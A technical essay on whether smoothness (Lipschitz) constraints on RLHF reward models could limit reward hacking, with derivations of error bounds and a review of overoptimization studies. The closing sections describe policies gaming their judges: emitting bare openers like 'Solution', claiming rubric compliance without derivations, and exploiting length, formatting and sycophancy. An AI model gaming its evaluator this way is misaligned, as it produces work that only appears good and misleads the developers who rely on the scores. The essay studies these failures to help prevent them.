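# Could smoothness constraints on reward models limit exploitation by strong policy optimization?

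## What is a reward model, and how does a policy exploit it?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to the output of another model. Developers train it on human or AI judgments about which outputs are better, then fine-tune a language or image model to produce outputs that score higher. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard step in building chat assistants. The score only approximates the true reward, which is the quality the designer wants, so under strong optimization the fine-tuned model can end up producing outputs that score high without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to constrain the reward model to be smooth, so that a small change in the output cannot change the score much.

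### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and each step appends that token to the text. Only the reward is not known in advance. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but a summary or a piece of advice has no such result, so developers have to infer the reward from data, usually by asking raters which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

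The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons, turns these choices into scores. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and the logistic function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. To fit the scores, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust its parameters φ. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the usual training loss, the average over the data of

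−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. The loss falls as the model gives chosen responses a larger lead.

This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every response's score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, but the scale is meaningful because a score difference is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. The comparisons cover only the responses that raters saw, so the score for any other response is an extrapolation.

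### Optimizing against the score

The model to be fine-tuned is the policy π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A copy from before reinforcement learning serves as the reference policy π_ref. The most common objective is to choose π so as to maximize

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score when prompts x come from a dataset and responses y come from the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favors responses that π_ref rarely gave. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. In practice, training subtracts β times the log-ratio from each response's score and passes the result to a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly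 proximal policy optimization, or PPO (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*).

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference policy as both a language prior and a trust region: the penalty holds the policy near fluent text, and near the region where the reward model had training data. The exact optimum shows how far that protection goes. It is

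π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_φ(x, y) / β),

which means that every response keeps its old probability times a factor exponential in its score. Reward error, the score minus the true reward, sits in the same exponent. Suppose that β is 0.1, that all responses deserve the same score, and that one of them gets 2 points too many. Its weight grows by a factor of e^20, about 485 million. If the reference policy would have given that response once in a million samples, the optimal policy gives it more than 99 percent of the time.

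Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives bounds that depend on the reference policy's probabilities, because extra samples change the policy very little when one response already has most of the probability.

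### The overoptimization curves

At some point in such training, the score often keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimization. Measuring it is expensive because each point on the curve needs new human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimized policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies. They could measure both the proxy score and the gold score throughout optimization.

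With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a is the initial rate of gain and b controls the decline, and their values differ for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the score returns to its starting value. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and declines more gently. Its formula fails very close to the start, where the slope would be infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it still fitted.

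One of the prompts behind these averages asked what is full of holes but still holds water. When the proxy picked the best of ten answers from the policy, it chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold score does not fall steadily for any one prompt, though. At n = 30,000, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

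Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores held up longer. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Policy size made little difference to overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve without raising the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods.

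Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy leaving the region that the proxy's training data covered, where features that used to go with quality no longer do. Ordinary noise would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected true reward would rise with the proxy score at a slope of Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). Noise with the same variance as the true reward would therefore halve the gain without reversing it.

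### What later work confirmed and qualified

The same rise and fall also appears well outside the original setting. Rafailov and colleagues studied direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score and found the same pattern for three such algorithms. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data do not establish the exact form. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls under several reward models. This is useful evidence because the true reward there is whether the answer is correct, not another network's score.

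In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. With more candidates, the top score is more likely to be a large overestimate. They also list other ways the true reward can change as optimization increases, including steady improvement, so a decline is typical but not guaranteed.

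The square root comes from best-of-n sampling. If the rewards of sampled responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of n lies about s·√(2 log n) above the average, while the KL divergence is about log n, so the gain grows with √KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the gain can grow no faster than √KL whenever very high rewards are about as rare under the reference policy as in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if the reward error has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with no more true reward than the base model, even under a KL penalty. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed.

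Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of preference data. In their model, M comparisons and a given KL budget allow a gain of order √min(log M, KL), so a KL budget much larger than log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to 8,192. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, though log M did nearly as well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 percent, so collecting more data is a slow way to limit overoptimization.

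Another way to limit exploitation is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Wolf and colleagues repeated this cycle four times with small models. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but most of the benefit had come by the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every design they used.

Gao's results suggest that a more accurate reward model can withstand more optimization before the policy exploits it, as does *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), where PPO began to overoptimize sooner when a smaller dataset had produced a less accurate proxy. The clearest contrary evidence comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models are language models that compare two stories and write a verdict, some of them after reasoning.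 The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight matched settings the policies trained with them had lower peak gold ratings. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent. Loosening the regularization also raised the gold rating over the range they tried, from under 400 to over 1,100 on an Elo scale like that of chess ratings. The best run peaked at a recorded divergence of under one nat, so it may never have reached the point where further optimization lowers the gold rating.

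Raychev and colleagues also found a problem with gold models in general. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. The gold model still rated these stories well, but someone who read a few hundred of them might not. A gold model is itself a learned network that makes errors, and Gao and colleagues said the main thing their design left out was the gap between their labels and real human intent.

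### Lipschitz functions

The smoothness that the remedy calls for has an exact definition. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set it out for neural networks. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for every pair of inputs u and v,

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L · distance(u, v).

If a reward model has L = 2 and two responses are 0.5 apart, their scores can differ by at most 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability that raters prefer one to the other is then at most 73 percent. With L = 0.2, the scores can differ by at most 0.1, and the maximum probability drops to about 52 percent.

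L depends on the units of the score. Halving every score halves L, and halving β as well leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A small L therefore means little unless β is also known.

A Lipschitz bound can be global, holding for every pair of inputs, or local, holding only within a stated region. The function x² has a Lipschitz constant of 2 between 0 and 1, a constant of 20 between 0 and 10, and no finite constant over all real numbers. Local constants are often much smaller than the global one and so give tighter limits. But optimization changes the policy's responses, and a bound that held around the reference policy's responses may not hold around the new ones.

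In optimization theory, a "smooth" function is one whose gradient is Lipschitz continuous, so its slope changes gradually. This is different from capping how fast a reward can change, which limits the size of the slope, and neither property implies the other. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The slope of x² changes at a constant rate but grows without limit. A reward model can therefore satisfy a cap on its slope and still have sharp corners like the one in |x|.

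### Distances between texts

The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance. There are several ways to measure the distance between two responses to the same prompt, and each makes "L-Lipschitz" a different constraint.

Edit distance is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. "The tablets are safe for children" and "The tablets are not safe for children" are one edit apart, so a tight bound would force the reward model to score them almost alike, although one may be sound advice and the other dangerous. A good paraphrase can be forty edits away, where the same bound allows a score difference forty times as large. Long texts can be even further apart. With L = 0.1, the scores of two responses that differ in 500 tokens may differ by 50 points. Some bound always exists, because different texts are at least one edit apart and L therefore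 never needs to exceed the range of the scores. Calling a reward model Lipschitz in edit distance is therefore uninformative unless the constant is given.

Embedding distance can be measured between the vectors that a network assigns to each token. Gradients exist in this space, and the standard theory applies directly. But most points in it correspond to no text, so much of a bound's effect is on inputs that no policy can produce. Inserting one word at the start of a response also shifts every later token by one position, so a single edit can produce a large distance. The alternative is to use an embedding model to condense the whole response into one vector. Distance then depends on which responses that model has learned to place close together. If it maps a true statement and a false one to the same vector, the distance between them is zero and a Lipschitz reward must score them equally.

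A designer would want distance to measure difference in meaning, so that paraphrases are close together and a reversed medical recommendation is far from the original. A cap on how fast reward can change with distance would then rule out few distinctions worth making. Nobody has a formula for this distance, so a working version would rely on human judgments or on a trained model of similarity, which is another learned approximation with its own errors.

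### The policy as an adversary

Changing a few pixels in a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, even when a person can't see the change. Gao and colleagues consider such adversarial examples closely related to overoptimization. An attacker searches near a picture for an input that the classifier gets wrong. Similarly, reinforcement learning searches the policy's possible responses for ones that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores too highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimization as pushing the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. The policy needs no intent to exploit the reward model, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well, even if the scores are too high.

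Researchers have defended image classifiers against such attacks partly by limiting how sharply a network's output can change with its input, in some cases with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the decision. Smoothness constraints would apply the same idea to reward models. If the errors a policy finds are narrow spikes, where the score rises sharply between two similar responses, then a cap on the slope limits their height. With a maximum slope of L = 2, a response can score 3 points higher than a correctly judged one only if the distance between them is at least 1.5.

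## What could a smoothness bound guarantee about an optimized policy?

Limiting the slope of a reward model limits how much its score can differ between two similar responses. Developers also need to know how far a policy's average score can drift from its average true reward during training. They can't determine this from accuracy on held-out comparisons alone, because an optimized policy writes responses unlike the ones that raters compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, lists identifying the conditions under which optimizing a proxy stays safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

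If the reward model and the true reward are both Lipschitz, a few lines of algebra bound the drift. Steps below without a named source are derived here from the definitions.

### Adding the two slopes

Fix a prompt x and a distance between responses. Suppose that the reward model r_φ is L-Lipschitz in that distance and the true reward r* is M-Lipschitz. Write ε(y) = r_φ(x, y) − r*(x, y) for the reward error. Between two responses y and y₀, the error changes by the change in score minus the change in true reward, so

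|ε(y) − ε(y₀)| ≤ (L + M) · distance(y, y₀).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) states without proof the general rule behind this, that the Lipschitz constant of a sum of two functions is at most the sum of their Lipschitz constants. If raters labeled y₀, the error at y can exceed the error at y₀ by at most L + M times the distance between them. If L + M is 0.2 points per token edit, a response ten edits away from a labeled one can have at most 2 points more error.

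The bound limits how much the error can grow from its value at y₀. That value may already be large because raters provide noisy comparisons, and it also depends on the scores' arbitrary zero point. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the gap between average proxy and true reward depends on the units and offset of the scores, and suggests also reporting how much the gap has changed since the base policy. A smoothness bound limits that change.

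L + M is also a worst case, reached only where the score rises at its maximum slope while the true reward falls at its own. If the reward model matched the true reward perfectly, the error would not grow, however steep both functions were. But if L is smaller than M, the error must have a Lipschitz constant of at least M − L, because the score can't change as fast as the true reward does at its steepest. Lowering L can't bring the L + M bound below M, and training can't lower M because it depends on what people value.

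### From one response to a whole policy

To compare two policies, imagine pairing each response from the optimized policy with one from the reference policy. Within each pair, the error differs by at most L + M times the distance. Averaging over pairs bounds the difference in average error, and the best bound comes from the pairing with the shortest average distance. That shortest average is the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. So

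E_π[ε] − E_ref[ε] ≤ (L + M) · W(π, π_ref).

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) uses the same inequality for a Lipschitz cost function in imitation learning. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, a classical theorem, W equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. For any pair of policies, some error function therefore reaches the bound or comes arbitrarily close to it, so smoothness alone cannot guarantee a tighter one.

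*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the worst outcome has a simple formula, although the paper's own method computes it another way. When the Bradley-Terry training loss is treated as a function of the score difference, the highest average loss over all distributions within Wasserstein distance w equals the original average plus w. An adversary approaches that limit by moving a tiny amount of probability a very long way, to where the loss is steepest.

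An upper limit doesn't predict how much exploitation will occur, though, because that depends on the direction in which a policy moves as well as the distance. Wahi gives an example with three outputs, equally likely under the base policy, where only the second has any error, with a score of 1 and a true reward of 0. A policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.280 nats from the base, and its average error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another, with probabilities 0.33, 0.4 and 0.27, is only 0.013 nats away, but its average error rises to 0.4.

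Wasserstein distance can be small even when KL divergence is large or infinite. Asadi and colleagues describe two distributions whose KL divergence is infinite because they never overlap, although a short shift would turn one into the other. For an example with text, suppose the reference policy opens with "Great question!" once in 20,000 responses, the optimized policy always does, and the rest of the response is unaffected. The KL divergence is log 20,000, or about 9.9 nats. The Wasserstein distance in token edits is at most 3, counting the exclamation mark as a token, so with L + M = 0.2 the average error can grow by at most 0.6. Developers can penalize Wasserstein distance during training, but that constrains the policy, not the reward model.

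### The same bound in nats

Computing a Wasserstein distance between two distributions over long texts is rarely practical, whereas training runs routinely record KL divergence. Converting one to the other requires an assumption about the reference policy. A random quantity Z is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number t,

log E[exp(t(Z − E[Z]))] ≤ σ²t²/2.

A normal distribution satisfies this with σ equal to its standard deviation, and any quantity that satisfies it has tails at least as light as a normal distribution's. Suppose that every function with Lipschitz constant 1 is sub-Gaussian with parameter s when responses come from the reference policy. Roughly, s measures how widely the reference policy's responses are scattered, in units of the chosen distance. Then for every policy π,

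W(π, π_ref) ≤ s · √(2 KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

Conversely, if this inequality holds for every π, all those functions are sub-Gaussian with parameter s. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) credits this equivalence to Bobkov and Götze.

The argument is short. For any function f and any t > 0, a standard formula for KL divergence gives

t · (E_π[f] − E_ref[f]) ≤ KL + log E_ref[exp(t(f − E_ref[f]))].

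If f is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the last term is at most σ²t²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2 KL)/σ leaves E_π[f] − E_ref[f] ≤ σ√(2 KL). Mroueh proves this for the reward itself, which is where the √KL limit on reward gains comes from. Applying it to the error, whose parameter is at most (L + M)s, gives

growth in average error ≤ (L + M) · s · √(2 KL).

If L + M = 0.2 and s = 5, then (L + M)s = 1, and the average error can grow by at most √20 (about 4.5 points) at 10 nats and √200 (about 14.1 points) at 100 nats. If these points are Bradley-Terry log-odds, 4.5 of them would turn an even match into a 99 percent preference, so the guarantee is already loose at 10 nats.

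The limit keeps rising as optimization gets stronger. To hold it at 4.5 points as the KL divergence rises from 10 to 100, a developer would have to cut L + M from 0.2 to about 0.063. If the true reward accounts for 0.1 of that 0.2, this is impossible, because even a reward model with zero slope would leave a limit of 7.1 points.

The value s = 5 is optimistic for text. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) attributes to McDiarmid a result on Lipschitz functions of independent components. For n independent tokens, with distance measured as the number of positions that differ, it gives s = √n/2, which is 5 for a 100-token response. Tokens in real text are far from independent. If a policy refuses half the time and answers the other half, and the refusals and answers have no tokens in common, s is close to 50. The KL bound at 10 nats is then about 45 points, which is useless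 because two 100-token responses are at most 100 edits apart, so the error can't vary by more than 20 points. Even with s = 5, the KL bound reaches 20 points at 200 nats, and from there it is no tighter than that limit.

Limiting the error's range gives a similar result without any smoothness. Wahi shows that if the error always lies in an interval of width B, its average grows by at most B√(KL/2). The average also can't grow by more than B, however strong the optimization. With B = 2, the square-root formula allows the same 4.5-point increase at 10 nats, but the range limits the increase to 2. Clipping the scores would therefore give a better guarantee than smoothing them under heavy optimization, if the true reward also has a limited range.

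Wahi's formula is the special case of the smoothness bound in which any two different responses are a distance of 1 apart. According to *Convergence rate and concentration inequalities for Gibbs sampling in high dimension* (2014), every distribution then satisfies the transport inequality with s = 1/2, and a function's Lipschitz constant is its range. Substituting these values gives B√(KL/2). Smoothness can improve on this only if the distance reflects which responses deserve similar scores.

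### What the bound says about the true reward

A limit on error growth seems to promise that a large enough rise in the score must include some real improvement. It doesn't. The rise in true reward equals the rise in score minus the growth in error, so it is at least

(rise in score) − (L + M) · W.

But the score is L-Lipschitz, so it can't have risen by more than L · W. The guaranteed change in true reward is therefore never better than −M · W, which the true reward's own smoothness already guarantees. In the worked example, if L and M are both 0.1, knowing L does not rule out the score rising by as much as 2.2 points at 10 nats while the true reward falls by the same amount. Together, the rise and the fall make up the 4.5 points of error growth.

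To guarantee that the true reward improves, we need a bound on the slope of the reward model's error. If the error has Lipschitz constant K, the true reward must rise whenever the score rises by more than K · W. The score can rise that much only if K is smaller than L. Establishing a small K means showing that the reward model's slopes closely match those of the true reward, which is a question of accuracy rather than smoothness.

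A small L can still protect the true reward indirectly, by limiting how far the policy moves. Any policy that does at least as well as the reference policy on the usual training objective must gain at least β · KL in score. It can't gain more than L · s · √(2 KL). Combining these gives

KL ≤ 2(L · s / β)².

With L = 0.1, s = 5 and β = 0.1, the policy stays within 50 nats, and if M is 0.1, the true reward can fall by at most 5 points. Halving L reduces these limits to 12.5 nats and 2.5 points. Doubling β would have the same effect without changing the reward model.

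The case for smoothing must therefore rest on an effect that these worst-case formulas leave out. Because L is the reward model's steepest slope anywhere, a training method could lower it by flattening a few spikes, without changing the broad trend or weakening the useful signal. A larger β weakens the useful signal along with the errors. Whether smoothing helps depends on whether the errors that policies exploit are spikes.

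### Heavy tails

The KL bound needs light tails. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), goes to infinity as x grows. They prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean and still have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

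The construction moves a small probability c/t onto outcomes that score above a threshold t. This raises the mean score by about c and adds a KL divergence of roughly c/t times the logarithm of the inverse of those outcomes' original probability. Suppose scores above t have probability t⁻³. Moving a probability of one in 100,000 onto scores above a million then raises the mean by 10 or more and adds about 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean by 10 would require 50 nats.

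The result also applies to language models because appending a token always has the same effect on the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore reproduce any reweighting of finished texts. When the reward error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while their KL divergence from the base model approaches zero, which leaves their true reward no better than the base model's. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They don't prove that training will find such a policy. When the KL penalty is proportional to the divergence, they expect score and divergence to grow together instead.

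By contrast, they prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The same contrast appears when an optimizer keeps only responses that score above a rising threshold. Their average true reward grows without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent, but returns to the average before selection if the error's tail is heavy enough.

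Independence is a strong assumption, and the researchers think that real reward models violate it. One of their examples shows how optimization can fail without it. The true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet almost every very high score comes from a mediocre response with a large positive error, because the noise produces such scores far more often than the true reward does alone. The paper gives the limiting average true reward as 0. It is actually 1, because higher true rewards within the noisy range still have an advantage, but the paper is still right that optimization stops producing better responses.

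Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of tail real reward models have, using a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal for the OpenAssistant model on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

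Random sampling seldom reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

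Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found wide differences between prompts. This suggests that pooled scores can hide such differences. They use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to a fixed maximum, so their result doesn't contradict Kwa's.

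A Lipschitz bound would replace such measurements with a proof. If the reference policy is concentrated, meaning that s is finite and moderate, the scores of an L-Lipschitz reward model are sub-Gaussian with parameter L · s. A policy with a small KL divergence then cannot have an enormous average score. The same holds for the error if the true reward is Lipschitz or has a limited range. The guarantee can weaken considerably even if the tails are only somewhat heavier than sub-Gaussian. Mroueh's bound for sub-gamma distributions, whose tails fall between normal and exponential, has an extra term proportional to KL itself.

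A Lipschitz bound would exclude the kind of reward used in experiments with artificial heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO after adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The model learned to write "the" repeatedly, and its proxy reward passed a billion. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so no two were more than 256 edits apart. Since scores began near zero, some single edit must have raised the score by at least about 4 million points.

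Zhang and colleagues made tails heavier without changing which response scored higher, by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but was much more stable with a Rényi penalty, which punishes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. Raising scores to the eighth power multiplies the slope by more than 17,000 at a score of 3, so a tight Lipschitz bound would have ruled out this transformation too.

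The measured reward models already looked light-tailed, so protection from heavy tails would mostly matter for future reward models or unusual prompts. It wouldn't have prevented the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this overoptimization came from dependence between error and true reward, with the policy activating features that raise the score but reduce quality. A Lipschitz bound doesn't make error and true reward independent.

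### When the true reward has no useful slope limit

The bounds above assume that the true reward changes gradually, but many true rewards don't. Theorists often make this assumption anyway, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does in its account of sharpness. If right mathematical answers earn 1 point and wrong ones 0, and a single token can decide whether an answer is right, then M is 1 in edit distance. With L = 0.1 and s = 5, the limit on error growth at 10 nats would be about 25 points, even though the true reward never varies by more than 1.

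It makes more sense here to use the true reward's range. If its values span B points, its average can't fall by more than B, so

growth in average error ≤ L · s · √(2 KL) + B.

At 10 nats this gives 3.2 points instead of 25. The score still stays within its slope limit, and the true reward can jump any number of times. But this version can't rule out the worst case for the true reward, in which every correct answer becomes wrong.

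In edit distance, every reward on text has some Lipschitz constant, even the one that gave a billion points for "the". Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that fixing the vocabulary and the maximum length makes the set of complete responses finite. Some constant therefore also exists under any other distance that is never zero between different texts. (The Wasserstein distance in their title is between reward functions, not texts.) Kwa and colleagues face a similar problem, because a reward on a finite set can't be strictly heavy-tailed. They call it effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. Similarly, a Lipschitz constant guarantees something only if it is small, and judging that requires something to compare it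 with.

### Small compared with what?

Rescaling the scores and β together changes L but not the optimal policy, which is why the bound on KL above depends on L/β rather than L alone. L and M can be added only if both rewards have the same unit. Bradley-Terry log-odds can serve as that unit if the reward model is well calibrated, but rescaled scores are no longer log-odds.

Some training algorithms discard the scale of the reward scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The results, called advantages, determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response. With that division, scaling every score down by a factor of 1,000 leaves the advantages unchanged, so a developer could report a Lipschitz constant 1,000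 times smaller after an identical training run.

Normalization can also undo real smoothing. Suppose a smoothed reward model scores two responses 1.00 and two others 1.01. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 1 and 2. A difference too small to matter to users can therefore affect the policy update as much as a large one. This becomes more likely late in training, when responses in a group are often similar.

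L is more informative when divided by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for the reference policy's responses to a given prompt. If L = 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1, one edit can change a score by up to 0.2 standard deviations. If L = 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, one edit can change it by up to 0.4 standard deviations. The second model's Lipschitz constant is ten times smaller, but one edit can change its scores twice as much relative to the differences that drive training.

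The standard deviation of a sub-Gaussian quantity can't exceed its parameter, so the scores of an L-Lipschitz model have a standard deviation of at most L · s. The ratio of L to that standard deviation is therefore at least 1/s, or 0.2 per edit when s is 5. This means the limit on how far the average score can rise is at least √(2 KL) standard deviations, which is 4.5 at 10 nats and 14.1 at 100. The same limit already holds for a reward model with normally distributed scores, without any smoothness constraint. For the models that Kwa and colleagues measured, smoothing could make the guarantee more certain, but it could hardly make the KL bound tighter. The Wasserstein bound has more room to improve, because it depends on how far the responses move and how steep the reward is along the way.

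## Which kinds of exploitation would a smooth reward model remove?

A cap on the slope limits how much reward a policy can gain over a given distance, so its effect depends on how much distance an exploit needs, which can range from one token to hundreds. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, or the tests and tools around the task. The shape of the reward error better predicts the effect of smoothing, because a weakness in a judge can be a narrow spike or a long, gentle slope.

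### Sharp peaks

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents an extreme spike. The researchers used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge a policy's answers during training. Training collapsed, with the policy writing only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge kept rewarding these openers although no reasoning followed, and even a single colon could earn a positive reward.

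A yes-or-no verdict jumps between two values, so a slope limit would require the judge to return a graded score, such as its probability of answering yes. Suppose this score runs from 0 to 1 and the slope limit L is 0.1 per token edit. A lone colon could then score at most 0.1 more than an empty answer, while a full solution, hundreds of tokens away, could still score 1, so the policy would get more reward by writing a solution. This works only if the judge scores the empty answer near zero, because the bound limits only the differences between scores.

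The same bound that would stop the policy from writing only "Solution" would also leave it little incentive to get every digit of a mathematical answer right. A solution with one wrong digit in its final answer is one edit from the correct solution, so it would have to score at least 0.9 if the correct one scored 1.

Wider peaks are harder to remove. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge graded responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. During training, a baseline policy increasingly produced responses that claimed to satisfy the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the prompt asked for, and the judge could still score them highly. Such a claim might take 20 tokens. With L = 0.1, 20 tokens can add up to 2 points, more than the whole 0-to-1 scale, so the bound doesn't limit the gain. Limiting it to 0.2 would require L = 0.01, and then no 50-token answer could score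 more than 0.5 above an empty one.

### Gentle slopes in the wrong direction

Many familiar exploits involve no peak in the reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain short phrases among the patterns that policies exploit. Wang and colleagues add politeness and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). Each instance of such a feature may raise the score very little, but a policy can keep adding more.

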